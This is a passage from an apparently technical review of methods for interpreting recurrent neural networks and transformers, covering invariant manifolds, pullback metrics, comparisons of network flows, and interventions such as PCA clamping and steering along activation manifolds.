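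Marraffa and colleagues instead use spectral submanifolds. A surface is invariant if a trajectory that starts on it stays on it. In a linear system, the plane through any two eigenvectors is invariant. A nonlinear system has invariant surfaces, usually curved, that are tangent to this plane at the fixed point, provided the eigenvalues avoid certain exact whole-number relations. The spectral submanifold is the smoothest of these surfaces. If it is tangent to the slowest directions, nearby trajectories approach it quickly and then move along it.

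To find one, Marraffa and colleagues locate a fixed point, compute its eigenvalues and keep the one or two slowest directions, which a wide gap should separate from the rest. They then fit a polynomial surface to simulated trajectories and a polynomial equation to the motion along it. In one dimension the equation is

dη/dt = a_1 η + a_2 η² + … + a_5 η⁵

where η is the position along the curve. Unlike a linear equation, this one can be zero at several places, so a single model can contain both choices and the boundary between them.

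The method was applied to a 100-unit network that performs a decision task from a 2013 study by Mante and colleagues. The network receives two streams of evidence and a context cue, and must report the sign of the stream the cue selects. That study described a line attractor, along which the state moves as relevant evidence accumulates.

Marraffa and colleagues find that, while the evidence is off, the network has a single stable fixed point in the region where trials begin. Trajectories reach a one-dimensional submanifold and then move slowly along it towards that point, which makes the curve look like a row of slow points. While the evidence is on, an unstable fixed point lies between two stable ones, one for each choice, and the state follows a one-dimensional curve from the unstable point to one of the stable points.

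With the evidence on, test trajectories lay about 0.007 from the fitted curve on average, and the reduced model predicted trajectories with a mean error of about 0.03. With the evidence off, both errors were about 0.05. One dimension therefore reproduces the behaviour of 100 units quite well, though less well when the evidence is off, which is the period the slow points belong to.

The relevant evidence works mainly by moving the unstable point, as in the one-unit network. At an input of 0.036, it pushes the state along the curve away from the correct choice, but the network still chooses correctly because its starting state lies on the correct side of the unstable point. Changing the irrelevant evidence from −0.036 to 0.036 barely alters the motion along the curve, as the task requires.

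The number of fixed points changes when the evidence is weak. Pairs of fixed points appear or vanish at four values of the relevant input, all between −0.015 and 0.020. The network's weakest training inputs, ±0.009, fall inside that range, so a description with three fixed points may not hold for those trials.

Whether the network has a line attractor depends partly on the timescale. If displacements along the slow curve decay with a time constant of ten trials, 90 per cent of the stored evidence survives one trial, so the curve serves the task almost as well as a true line attractor. Switching the evidence off halfway through a trial would separate the two accounts better. A true line attractor would hold the partial total, whereas on the curve that Marraffa and colleagues describe, a small total should decay towards the central fixed point and a larger one should continue to a choice. They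 analysed the period before the evidence arrives and did not examine this kind of interruption.

Their other two networks show what a reduced model can add to a picture of a loop. A 100-unit network that generates sine waves has a limit cycle on a two-dimensional surface. For a target frequency of 1.9 Hz, the full network oscillated at 1.91 Hz and the reduced model at 1.92 Hz. The error in the predicted trajectories was much larger, at about 0.5. Small frequency differences may explain part of this error, since they build up into large phase differences.

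Marraffa and colleagues find only two fixed points, one stable and one unstable, on what had seemed to be a ring attractor in a 256-unit network that remembers an angle. A trajectory runs from the unstable point to the stable one around each side of the ring, so nearly every remembered angle must eventually drift to the same value. They argue that this loop would survive small changes to the weights, whereas a continuous ring of fixed points would not. They also suggest that all networks trained on short-term memory share the mechanism, but one network is weak evidence for such a broad claim.

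An embedding would show a ring in either case. Pooling trials with different inputs can also make the input look like a second quantity that the network stores. In the decision network, each value of the evidence has its own slow curve, and together these curves form a surface. Position across the surface corresponds only to the input the network was receiving.

### How distances change during a trial

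Fixed points say little about a network that finishes its computation before it settles. Pellegrino and Chadwick therefore follow how far apart two slightly different inputs drive the hidden state, from the start of the trial to the end. For a network with the equation

dh/dt = W φ(h) − h + B u(t)

let κ_i be a number that specifies the input, such as the strength of one stream of evidence. The vector a_i = ∂h/∂κ_i records how the state would change if κ_i were slightly larger. It follows its own equation,

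da_i/dt = (W φ′(h) − I) a_i + B ∂u/∂κ_i

and starts from zero, because the network begins each trial in the same state. Here φ′(h) is a diagonal matrix that holds the slope of each unit's nonlinearity. The pullback metric is the table of inner products

G_ij = a_i · a_j

and two trials whose inputs differ by small amounts dκ_i lie a squared distance Σ G_ij dκ_i dκ_j apart. The name reflects the fact that G measures distances between inputs by how far apart the network places them.

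A simple linear case shows what the metric detects. If a network adds up relevant evidence perfectly and lets irrelevant evidence decay at a rate of 1, the two vectors a_i have lengths t and 1 − e^(−t) at time t. At t = 0.1 the lengths are 0.100 and 0.095, so the network is almost equally sensitive to both streams. At t = 10 they are 10 and about 1, so it is about ten times as sensitive to the relevant stream.

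Pellegrino and Chadwick trained a network on a task similar to the one Marraffa and colleagues studied. Early in a trial, the metric was about equally large for both streams of evidence and for elapsed time. By the time the network had to answer, the entries for irrelevant evidence and time had shrunk, which left the manifold close to one-dimensional. The manifold had also stretched along the relevant direction near the decision boundary, so slightly positive and slightly negative evidence ended up far apart. By then, changing the irrelevant input had little effect on the readout, which supports the interpretation that the network was discarding it.

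In a second task, the network saw two angles in turn and had to reproduce them in order after a delay. The states formed a loop after the first angle and a torus after the second. The torus kept its shape during the delay. While the network reported one angle, the torus shrank along the other, and the readout became more sensitive to the reported angle. Pellegrino and Chadwick also prove that the states during the delay lie on a torus with one dimension for each remembered angle.

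A single embedding of all the states would hide most of this change. If the first angle accounts for 80 per cent of the stretching during the first report and 20 per cent during the second, averaging over both reports gives 50 per cent. A researcher without the equations could embed the states from each moment separately, but would need many trials with the same timing.

The metric can also help compare networks. *Geometry-aware similarity metrics for neural representations on Riemannian and statistical manifolds* (2026) uses it to compare a recurrent network with a state-space model, whose recurrent dynamics are linear, on a memory task. Only the recurrent network's geometry stayed similar throughout the delay, perhaps because linear dynamics cannot create a ring attractor.

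Pellegrino and Chadwick acknowledge that different networks can produce the same metric. They also compute the metric for one fixed sequence of noise at a time, so it does not describe how the manifold varies between noisy trials.

### The same surface with different flows

The storage ring and the timing ring described earlier had the same shape but moved differently. Nartallo-Kaluarachchi, Lambiotte and Goriely (2026), in *Embedding stochastic dynamics in latent manifolds of recurrent neural networks*, provide a general recipe for building such pairs. They restrict the hidden state to a plane, h = Γ y + b, where y holds two coordinates, by writing the recurrent weights as W = Γ W_s. Without noise, the motion within the plane is

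dy/dt = −y + W_s tanh(Γ y + b) + I_s

where I_s is a constant input. Apart from the −y, the right-hand side is an ordinary feedforward network with one hidden layer. With enough units, such a network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region, so the plane can carry almost any flow.

To create memories, they use a flow that runs downhill in a landscape V with several wells. With noise of strength σ, the network visits each state in proportion to

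π(y) ∝ exp(−2V(y)/σ²)

They then add a second flow R that satisfies ∇ · (Rπ) = 0. This means R carries as many visits into each small patch as out of it, so π does not change. For example, if V depends only on the distance from a centre, R can be a rotation around that centre at any speed, in either direction.

A network with R and one without it can therefore produce the same cloud of points, however many states the researcher saves. A diffusion map computed from independent samples of those states converges to the same result for both networks, at any α.

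Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues built 128-unit networks that cycle among three, four or five wells without any input. They also built a 256-unit network with four wells that stays in one until an input tilts the landscape towards another. If an experimenter applies the four inputs in order, this network visits four clumps of states in sequence, as the four-well cycling network does. The cycling network has learned this order, but in the 256-unit network the order comes from the inputs.

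These examples were constructed with a flat surface and specially arranged noise. They prove that geometry does not determine dynamics, but they do not show that training often produces such pairs.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) trained networks to turn random noise into sequences of symbols with the same statistics as those from a hidden Markov model, which jumps at random among a few source states. Without noise, the network settled at the same fixed point from every starting state they tried. With noise, its hidden states gathered in separate clusters with different outputs. This cloud is misleading because it suggests that the network has an attractor for each source state, as one would expect from the task.

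The clusters are places where the state lingers while noise keeps it moving around a closed orbit. Within a cluster, random inputs build up until they carry the state into a small unstable zone, from which it moves quickly and almost predictably to the next cluster. Stronger noise makes the orbit larger. The number of clusters doesn't reliably match the number of source states. When the source was a chain that jumped only between neighbouring states, networks trained on up to five source states formed no more slow regions than a network trained on two, and adjusted their readouts instead.

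A researcher using only an embedding might report several attractors here, and one using only fixed points would find only one attractor and miss the orbit. Running the network without noise shows that the clusters are not attractors. To explain the switching, Torre and colleagues had to study the motion with noise. They traced the switching to two groups of three units and checked their account by intervening on those units.

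### One task, several solutions

Even a complete account of one network may not apply to another. In 2019, Maheswaranathan and colleagues compared thousands of trained networks and concluded that their geometry varied with the architecture, but the arrangement of fixed points and the paths between them was largely universal. In *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021), Turner, Dabholkar and Barak found more variety with other tasks and unfamiliar inputs.

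Their simplest network has two units and must move from the state (1, 0) to (0, 1) in 10 units of time. They trained it from 10,000 random sets of starting weights. Some networks learned a stable fixed point near the target, some learned a limit cycle that passes close to it, and others passed through the target at time 10 and then decayed to zero. The loss measures only the state at time 10, so it does not favour any of these solutions.

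Turner and colleagues then trained 400 networks on each of three larger tasks. In one, the network had to remember the size of a pulse and compare it with the size of a later pulse. Some networks stored the size as an approximate fixed point and others as an oscillation, although their training settings were the same. In another, the network had to measure the interval between two pulses and produce its own pulse after an equal interval. One network used a single path for both intervals. The first pulse started it along this path toward the output, and the second sent it back to an earlier point. When the second pulse came much later than in training, the network responded before that pulse arrived.

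Such differences may be invisible in the training range, where all the networks give the right answers. When Turner and colleagues reduced each network to a graph of its main states and transitions, the 400 networks trained on the interval task fell into a few types. Features of the activity on ordinary trials partly predicted a network's type, so the geometry contained some information about what the network would do outside the training range.

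Tolmachev and Engel (2025), in *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks*, traced some of the variety to the nonlinearity f. They trained 100 networks for each of six architectures on a decision task with a context cue, and analysed the best 50 of each. The architectures combined three nonlinearities with two rules for the connections. The nonlinearities included the hyperbolic tangent, which levels off at −1 and 1, and the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs zero for negative input and passes positive input unchanged.

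In the ReLU networks, the stable fixed points for each context gathered at two ends, one for each choice, while in the hyperbolic tangent networks they spread over sheets that still reflected the irrelevant evidence. Tolmachev and Engel fitted a small circuit to each of the ten best networks per architecture and found two ways of ignoring the irrelevant evidence. In a ReLU network, the context cue inhibits the units that receive this evidence. In a hyperbolic tangent network, the cue drives those units to the top of their range, where more input has almost no effect, and drives the relevant units to the bottom.

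In an example of the second method, the irrelevant unit has a resting input of 2 and the relevant unit has one of −2. Their activities, 0.96 and −0.96, cancel at the output. A stimulus of 2 raises the relevant unit's activity by 0.96, to 0, but raises the irrelevant unit's by only 0.04. Even a stronger stimulus cannot raise the irrelevant unit's activity above 1. Inhibition does not limit the response to strong stimuli in this way. If the cue subtracts 1 from a ReLU unit's input, an irrelevant stimulus of 0.8 has no effect, but one of 1.5 produces an activity of 0.5.

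The two circuits should therefore respond differently to irrelevant evidence stronger than any in training. In simulations, such evidence biased the choices of the ReLU networks but not those of the hyperbolic tangent networks, as predicted, so the difference in fixed points probably reflects a real difference in how the networks solve the task. A control supports this conclusion, since the fixed points of the different architectures were largely indistinguishable before training. The shapes of the trajectories already differed in untrained networks, so a difference in an embedding of trajectories is weaker evidence of a different solution.

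Other details of training also affect which solution a network learns. In a mathematical model of a memory task, *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks* (2026) finds that keeping the weights small favours storing the memory along one direction, while keeping the activity small favours briefly amplifying the stimulus and spreading it over many directions. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) finds several internal structures for the same task and loss function, and recommends checking a proposed mechanism across many training runs.

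### Comparing flows instead of shapes

Because shapes can mislead and networks vary, researchers need to compare how the states move. *MARBLE* (Gosztolai, Peach and colleagues, 2025) does this from trajectories alone, so it also suits brain recordings. It draws an arrow from each saved state to the next, links nearby states into a graph that approximates the manifold, and describes each state by the pattern of arrows around it. A neural network learns to turn these patterns into short vectors, placing those from neighbouring states close together. Each network or condition becomes a cloud of vectors, and the distance between two clouds is the least total movement needed to turn one into the other.

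A second mode ignores how each patch is rotated in state space. This is necessary for comparing separately trained networks because their units do not correspond. For an oscillator simulated on surfaces of different curvature, this mode detected the parameter value at which the limit cycle changes from unstable to stable, regardless of the curvature.

Gosztolai and colleagues tested MARBLE on networks that detect whether the same stimulus appeared twice. Training had produced two solutions with different fixed points and limit cycles. As a control, they generated two networks with the same fixed-point structure but different orientations in state space. MARBLE represented the control networks as similar and the two solutions as different. It also tracked gradual changes as the stimulus weakened, and identified the strength at which one network's accuracy fell suddenly to chance.

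Canonical correlation analysis, the linear method that Brennan and colleagues used to compare a monkey with a network, also distinguished the two solutions, but it did not detect the changes caused by weaker stimuli. The test therefore shows that MARBLE is more sensitive than this method to changes in flow, but not that MARBLE is needed to recognise a different solution. The activity of all the networks in this test also stayed in a plane, which is an easy surface to approximate.

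MARBLE partly solves the problem of identical clouds, because adding a circulating flow changes the arrows. Its mode that ignores rotation is less informative, however. In an example with straight and rotating flows, that mode captured only how the arrows spread apart or converged. Losing the direction of a loop is not always a fault, since turning a circle over in three dimensions makes a clockwise flow anticlockwise. The direction is meaningful only relative to a task variable, such as whether the animal is turning left or right.

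Comparing collections of local patterns also ignores how the patches fit together. A network with one limit cycle and a network with two identical, separate ones could contain each pattern in the same proportion. MARBLE might then fail to distinguish them, although only the second can store one bit by settling into one cycle or the other.

The researcher also has to group trials in which the network received the same inputs. Grouping them wrongly mixes different flows, and an unnoticed input can be mistaken for a difference in dynamics. For the networks that Torre and colleagues studied, the researcher could see the orbit in the arrows from noisy trials, but would need a second set of trials without noise to find that the orbit depends on the noise.

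With the equations in hand, a researcher can compare two flows without simulating any trajectories. Chen and colleagues train a smooth, reversible change of coordinates φ that tries to turn the flow f of one network into the flow g of another, so that

(∂φ/∂x) f(x) = c(x) g(φ(x)), with c(x) > 0

If this holds everywhere, the trajectories match one to one, and the networks have the same number and types of fixed points and limit cycles. Matching a large network to a simple two-dimensional template can also locate saddles and cycles that simulation would miss.

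By default, the method uses the factor c(x) to ignore differences in speed. But a memory that fades with a time constant of 1 second has the same trajectories as one with a time constant of 100 seconds, and only the slower one can support a task with a 10-second delay. Chen and colleagues note that their method can also take speed into account.

MARBLE cannot compare flows in regions that no trajectory has visited. The networks trained by Turner and colleagues and by Tolmachev and Engel often differed most clearly on inputs outside the training range, so two networks could have similar MARBLE results on ordinary trials and still fail in different ways on new ones. Researchers can use the networks' equations to examine the unvisited regions, but they still have to choose which inputs and states to examine.

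## Experiments that set or alter the hidden state

With a network's equations in hand, a researcher can also stop a trial partway, change the hidden state and let the network carry on. Such an experiment can show whether the network uses a variable, which a decoder cannot. Suppose a network adds up evidence x with two units:

h_1(t+1) = h_1(t) + x(t)
h_2(t+1) = h_1(t) + x(t)

The readout is the sign of h_1. After the first step both units hold the same total, so a decoder can recover this total perfectly from h_2 alone. Changing h_1 from 1 to −1 reverses the answer, but making the same change to h_2 leaves the answer unchanged, and unit 1 overwrites the new value of h_2 at the next step.

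### What an intervention has to control for

Almost any large change to the hidden state will hurt a network's performance, so a drop in performance is weak evidence about what the changed part encodes. The researcher needs to compare the effect with that of a similar change elsewhere. Torre and colleagues made this comparison in networks that imitate hidden Markov models, running altered and unaltered copies from the same state with identical noise. When they suppressed the few units they held responsible for switching, the state stopped moving between clusters. Suppressing other units did not have this effect. Strengthening the switching units carried the state past the opposite cluster, which is harder to explain as damage alone.

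Changing the hidden state can also push it off the manifold. Training shapes what a network does with the states it visits, and its response to other states can be arbitrary. On a ring of radius 1, the point halfway along a straight line between headings of 0 and 90 degrees lies 0.71 from the centre, and the point halfway between opposite headings is the centre itself. If the network fails at these points, the cause may be the unfamiliar state rather than the loss of the heading. Setting one coordinate to its average causes the same problem, because fixing cos θ at 0 leaves the state at (0, sin θ), which is on the ring only when θ is 90 or 270 degrees.

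Copying a complete hidden state from another trial keeps the network on the manifold. But if there is no noise and the network also receives that trial's remaining inputs, it has to repeat the rest of that trial, so the experiment cannot fail. To learn which part of the state matters, the researcher has to change one part and keep the rest.

*Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) includes both kinds of experiment, on recurrent networks that choose actions. In ordinary episodes, the networks most often took about 250 steps to converge on a solution. Starting from a hidden state saved after convergence cut this to about 50. The researchers then used canonical correlation analysis to split the saved state into directions. Convergence still took 50 steps when they kept the most strongly correlated directions and randomised the rest, but took 250 again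 when they randomised only the most strongly correlated ones, which therefore held the useful information.

### A clamp on principal components

In *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, Hawes and Nolan ran a more detailed set of interventions on agents that navigate a track 200 units long. An agent earns a reward by stopping between positions 95 and 105. At each step it chooses to stop or go, and going moves it forward by a random distance, which it receives as a speed input. A cue signals when the agent is in the reward zone on half the trials, and on the rest it has to work out its location by adding up its speeds. Trained agents still stopped in the right place when the speeds were halved or doubled, so they were tracking distance rather than time.

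Hawes and Nolan used 54 agent designs, which differed in the number of units, the nonlinearity and the layers before and after the recurrent network. They trained each design from three random starting points, for 162 variants in all, but only about half learned the task well enough to analyse. The agent they describe most fully has 512 recurrent units. They repeated the main clamping experiments on 92 successfully trained variants and got similar results.

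The clamp relies on the fact that PCA works in both directions. At every step, the researcher computes the principal component values z of the hidden state, changes some of them to get z′, and converts the result back into a hidden state:

z = Pᵀ(h − m)
h′ = m + P z′

Here m is the average hidden state and the columns of P are the principal components. The altered state h′ replaces h in both the readout and the next update. If P contains all 512 components and z′ = z, the formula returns h exactly.

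Hawes and Nolan first kept only the leading components and set the rest to zero, which was their average value. Four components were enough to track location, but the agent earned less reward with only four. It needed 15 to earn more than 99 per cent of the reward, and more than 35 to reach that level at speeds that were not used in training.

They then set single components to zero. The agent needed the first, second and fourth both to do the task and to track its location accurately. The third, which mainly encodes speed, seemed to matter only at unfamiliar speeds. The sixth explains 4.1 per cent of the variance, and setting it to zero barely affected how well a decoder could read location but cut performance on uncued trials by 93 per cent. A researcher looking only at variance and decoder accuracy would probably have discarded this component.

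To check that the sixth component's effect was not just a result of unfamiliar states, Hawes and Nolan compared the clamped activity with normal activity. The trajectory stayed on the original manifold, and each unit stayed within its usual range. By contrast, strengthening all the recurrent weights by 10 per cent drove the activity far off the manifold and reduced the reward to 12.8 per cent. This control is useful but does not completely rule out unfamiliar states, because units can each be within their normal range in a combination that the network never produces.

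In the most direct test of the map, Hawes and Nolan held the first two components at the values they normally have at a chosen location. When that location was far from the reward zone, the agent did not stop anywhere. When it was in the reward zone or just before it, the agent stopped all along the track. Even on cued trials, the agent responded to the cue only if the chosen location was close to the zone. The agent therefore uses this part of its hidden state as a location when it decides whether to stop.

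The test is coarse, however, because the agent can only stop or go. Positions 40 and 60 both call for going, so the agent's behaviour cannot show whether it distinguishes between them. Holding the components fixed also prevents the agent from using its speed to update its location, so the experiment tests only how the agent uses the map.

### Weak connections that correct the map

To study the updating, Hawes and Nolan broke the recurrent weight matrix into a sum of simpler matrices:

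W = Σ_i σ_i u_i v_iᵀ

Each term, or mode, responds to one pattern of activity, v_i, and produces another, u_i, with strength σ_i. The first two modes are on average about five times as strong as the rest. The patterns they produce closely match the first two principal components. The activity of these two modes tracks location but carries almost no information about speed.

A network rebuilt from the five strongest modes earned more than 75 per cent of the reward at the trained speeds, though it stopped too often after the reward zone. Networks needed at least 224 modes to earn more than 99 per cent. At half the trained speeds, a network with 128 modes earned no reward on uncued trials.

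The weak modes correct errors in the location estimate. Hawes and Nolan moved the agent at a constant speed and then changed the speed for one step. The activity in the first two modes moved too far or not far enough, depending on where the agent was. The full network corrected this error on the next step. When they cut the weight matrix down to two modes just before that step, the error remained. Keeping four modes reduced the error, but matching the full network required more than 224 modes.

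For example, suppose a burst of speed should advance the estimate by 4 units but advances it by 5. The weaker modes still carry information about the recent speed and the location, which together determine the error, so they can subtract the extra unit on the next step. Each weak mode contributes only a little. In tests at half speed, removing the inputs from the later modes to either of the first two quickly reduced the uncued reward to zero, while removing inputs to the later modes left it above 99 per cent.

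An agent that navigated a two-dimensional maze made the same kind of correction. After a change in speed, the error stayed below 0.2 units of activity with all the agent's modes but exceeded 1.0 with two modes.

Hawes and Nolan conclude that "manifold-level explanations are incomplete". A plot of the first two components shows the location estimate but not the many small signals that keep it accurate. The components are also a poor guide to which units matter. Hawes and Nolan silenced each unit's recurrent output in turn and measured how far the preferred stopping place moved. Altering fewer than 2 per cent of the units, chosen by this measure, shifted the stopping place predictably. Hawes and Nolan had to alter more units when they chose units by their contribution to the components.

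How far this conclusion reaches depends on how many dimensions the manifold description includes. When the clamp keeps 15 components, P has 15 columns, and the recurrent input becomes

W h′ = W P Pᵀ h + a constant

The matrix W P Pᵀ has a rank of at most 15, so it can be written as a sum of 15 modes. The clamping results therefore imply that 15 well-chosen modes, plus a constant input, are enough at the trained speeds, and that somewhat more than 35 are enough at new speeds. The 128 strongest modes of W failed at half speed because a mode's strength does not reliably show which connections matter. A description of the activity with a few dozen dimensions could include the error correction that a two-dimensional picture leaves out.

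### Getting back from an embedding to a hidden state

Hawes and Nolan also ran a nonlinear method, CEBRA, which gave a similar low-dimensional picture, but they used PCA for the clamp. A diffusion map would have made the experiment much harder because it has no equivalent of the formula m + P z′. The Nyström extension only maps hidden states to coordinates, so clamping a diffusion coordinate also requires an inverse map g from coordinates back to hidden states.

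The simplest inverse map averages the hidden states whose coordinates are closest to the chosen point. On a curved manifold, this pulls the result inwards. For example, the average of two states 60 degrees apart on a ring of radius 1 lies 0.87 from the centre. Another method is to search for a hidden state that the Nyström extension maps to the chosen point. But the extension also assigns coordinates to states far from the manifold, so the search can end at a state that the network would never reach.

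Kemeth and colleagues used geometric harmonics to set the internal state of their LSTM from diffusion coordinates. Their main difficulty was that a diffusion map normally keeps only a few eigenvectors. For the circle bent through six dimensions, the map keeps cos θ and sin θ and drops the higher harmonics, such as cos 2θ. No weighted sum of cos θ and sin θ equals cos 2θ, so a linear map back to the hidden state could not recover four of its six entries.

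Geometric harmonics replaces the missing functions by running a second kernel method on the coordinates that the first map kept. If y_i is the list of kept coordinates for state i, the new kernel is

C(i, j) = exp(−‖y_i − y_j‖² / 2ε)

The eigenvectors χ_a of C are functions on the map. On an evenly sampled ring, they include waves of every frequency the sample can represent, so a weighted sum of them can reproduce each unit's activity. For a new point, the researcher keeps the same weights and extends each eigenvector with the Nyström formula, using C in place of the hop probabilities. The researcher drops the eigenvectors with very small eigenvalues to avoid magnifying errors, but this also removes the finest detail from the reconstructed state.

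An inverse map can exist only if the diffusion coordinates determine the hidden state. Because Kemeth and colleagues computed theirs from measurements of the simulated chemical oscillator, the LSTM's internal state had to depend on recent measurements and not on where it started. They argue that the measurements gradually force this dependence. For the oscillator itself, the argument is exact. If a copy of the oscillator receives the true value of the measured concentration u, the error e in the other concentration follows

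de/dt = −u² e

and shrinks towards zero. Kemeth and colleagues note that there is no such proof for LSTMs in general. This is why they left out the first ten steps when they fitted the inverse map. Five measurements were enough to place a new case in their two-dimensional map because, by a theorem of Takens, 2n + 1 measurements are generally enough to identify a point on an n-dimensional manifold.

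The accurate predictions that followed show that an inverse map can return a state from which a network can continue normally. They do not show that the LSTM uses either diffusion coordinate, because Kemeth and colleagues set its entire internal state to agree with real measurements. A researcher could test whether the LSTM uses a coordinate by embedding the hidden states themselves, changing that coordinate, mapping the result back and checking whether the output changes as predicted.

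Even a good inverse map returns only a typical state for each set of coordinates. If the network also stores something that the map leaves out, replacing h with g(y′) would erase it. The researcher can avoid this by adding only the difference between two typical states:

h′ = h + g(y′) − g(y)

where y holds the current coordinates and y′ the desired ones. The correction is accurate if the omitted variable and the changed one affect the hidden state independently.

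### Steering along curves in other networks

Researchers have recently made several interventions of this kind in transformers. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) examines how Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text of a fixed width, which requires tracking how many characters the current line contains. The model's average activity follows a twisting curve as the count goes from 1 to 150, and it takes six principal components to capture 95 per cent of the curve's variance. A linear decoder still recovered the count with an R² of 0.985, so accurate linear decoding does not show that the count lies along one straight direction.

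Removing this six-dimensional subspace made the model's predictions much worse only where the text was about to break. Removing a random subspace of the same size did not have this effect. Gurnee and colleagues then changed the character count that the model's activity represented in a 42-character line, by subtracting the average activity for the original count and adding the average for another. They also changed the count at the preceding word to keep the two consistent. This intervention changed whether the model broke the line, even when they altered only the six dimensions.

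In that experiment, the activity jumped directly from one count to another. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, followed the path between two values. They asked the language model Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, averaged its activity for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then moved the activity from one answer to another in 50 steps, along either a straight line or the curve:

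straight: (1 − t) h_0 + t h_1
curved: s((1 − t) u_0 + t u_1)

Here t runs from 0 to 1, u_0 and u_1 are the two positions along the curve, and s converts a position into activity. On the curved path from Monday to Thursday, the model's answer passed through Tuesday and Wednesday. On straight paths, the answer often jumped between nonadjacent days, and sometimes words that were not days became more likely than any single day.

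To compare the paths, Wurgaft and colleagues measured how far the output probabilities strayed from those that the model produces without intervention:

| Task | Curved path | Straight path |
|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The curved path has a built-in advantage because Wurgaft and colleagues fitted it through the average activity for the answers in between. Straight segments joining those averages might do almost as well. The scores show that a single straight line is a poor path, but not how much the exact shape of the curve matters.

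Wurgaft and colleagues partly addressed this by testing in the other direction. They chose a natural sequence of output probabilities and searched for activity that would produce it. The resulting paths were closer to the fitted curve than to a straight line. For days, R² was 0.77 with the curve and 0.42 with the line, and for ages it was 0.47 and 0.24. However, they searched only within 32 of the 64 principal components they had used to fit the curve, which makes a match more likely.

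Their last experiment used a recurrent network trained to predict the next video frame of a car driving in a valley. But they fitted the curve to the output of the network's image encoder, not to the hidden state that the network carries from step to step. Following the curve moved the car smoothly up the hill, while following a straight path produced blurred images of the car. Goodfire, the company behind this research, adds in *The World Inside Neural Networks* that some straight paths cross another part of the manifold, so the car suddenly appears somewhere else.

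The images are better evidence than the correlation of 0.99 that Wurgaft and colleagues report between distances along the curve and distances between outputs. For this task, they calculated the "output" probabilities for the car's position from how close the encoder's activity was to the average activity for each position. Both sets of distances come from the same activity, so a close match is not surprising.

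Moving the hidden state in a straight line can also change a second variable unintentionally. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave a small Llama model long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one closely matched the distribution. With the standard deviation fixed at 100, the activity followed a curve as the mean changed from 300 to 700. Moving the activity in a straight line from one end of the curve towards the other shifted the predicted mean to 500 but also spread the predictions out much more. Moving it along the curve mostly preserved the spread.

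This could happen, for example, if the halfway state mixes the two predictions. An equal mixture of distributions with means of 300 and 700 has the right mean, 500, but a standard deviation of 224 instead of 100.

The direction that best reveals a variable is not necessarily a good one for changing it. In the last layer, linear decoders identified the mean with 99 per cent accuracy, but pushing the activity along a direction taken from the decoders also distorted the spread. Sarfati and colleagues had more success when they combined many decoders, each tuned to a different mean, but only for means between about 300 and 500. They also found that the effects of the mean and the standard deviation on the activity do not simply add. A shift measured at one standard deviation may therefore be wrong at another, and the difference g(y′) − g(y) would then be wrong too.

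### What carries over to recurrent networks

Moving a hidden state along a straight path can take it off a curved manifold, but a recurrent network can partly correct this error. The network applies the same update at every step, and an attractor can pull the altered state back to the manifold, whereas in a transformer the altered activity passes through the remaining layers only once.

Suppose a ring attractor pulls every state straight outwards or inwards to the ring. A researcher sets the state at successive points on the straight line from heading 0° to heading 90° and lets the network settle from each one. The settled states will cover all the headings in between. On the line from 0° to 180°, the network settles at 0° from every point before the centre and at 180° from every point beyond it. The heading jumps without taking any value in between, much as the answers did in the language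 model.

Returning to the manifold does not always undo a push away from it. Near a line attractor, let p be the position along the line and q the distance from it, with

p(t+1) = p(t) + 0.3 q(t)
q(t+1) = 0.8 q(t)

If the researcher sets q to 1, q decays almost to zero within about 20 steps. Meanwhile, p increases by 0.3 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + …) = 1.5. The intervention was meant to leave the stored value p unchanged, but it changes p by more than the original change to q. The researcher therefore needs to measure the state both immediately after the intervention and several steps later.

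A researcher can also test the operation that a clamp blocks by changing the state once and then releasing it. In the track task, the researcher could move the agent's internal location from 40 to 60 while its actual location is 40. If the agent adds its later speeds to the new location, it should stop about 20 units early, near 80 instead of 100. Repeating this with shifts of different sizes would show whether the agent uses the whole map or only the part near the reward zone. Moving only the first two components might not be enough, because the weaker signals could still reflect the old location and partly reverse the change. The researcher would have to alter the related signals too, as in the line-breaking experiment.
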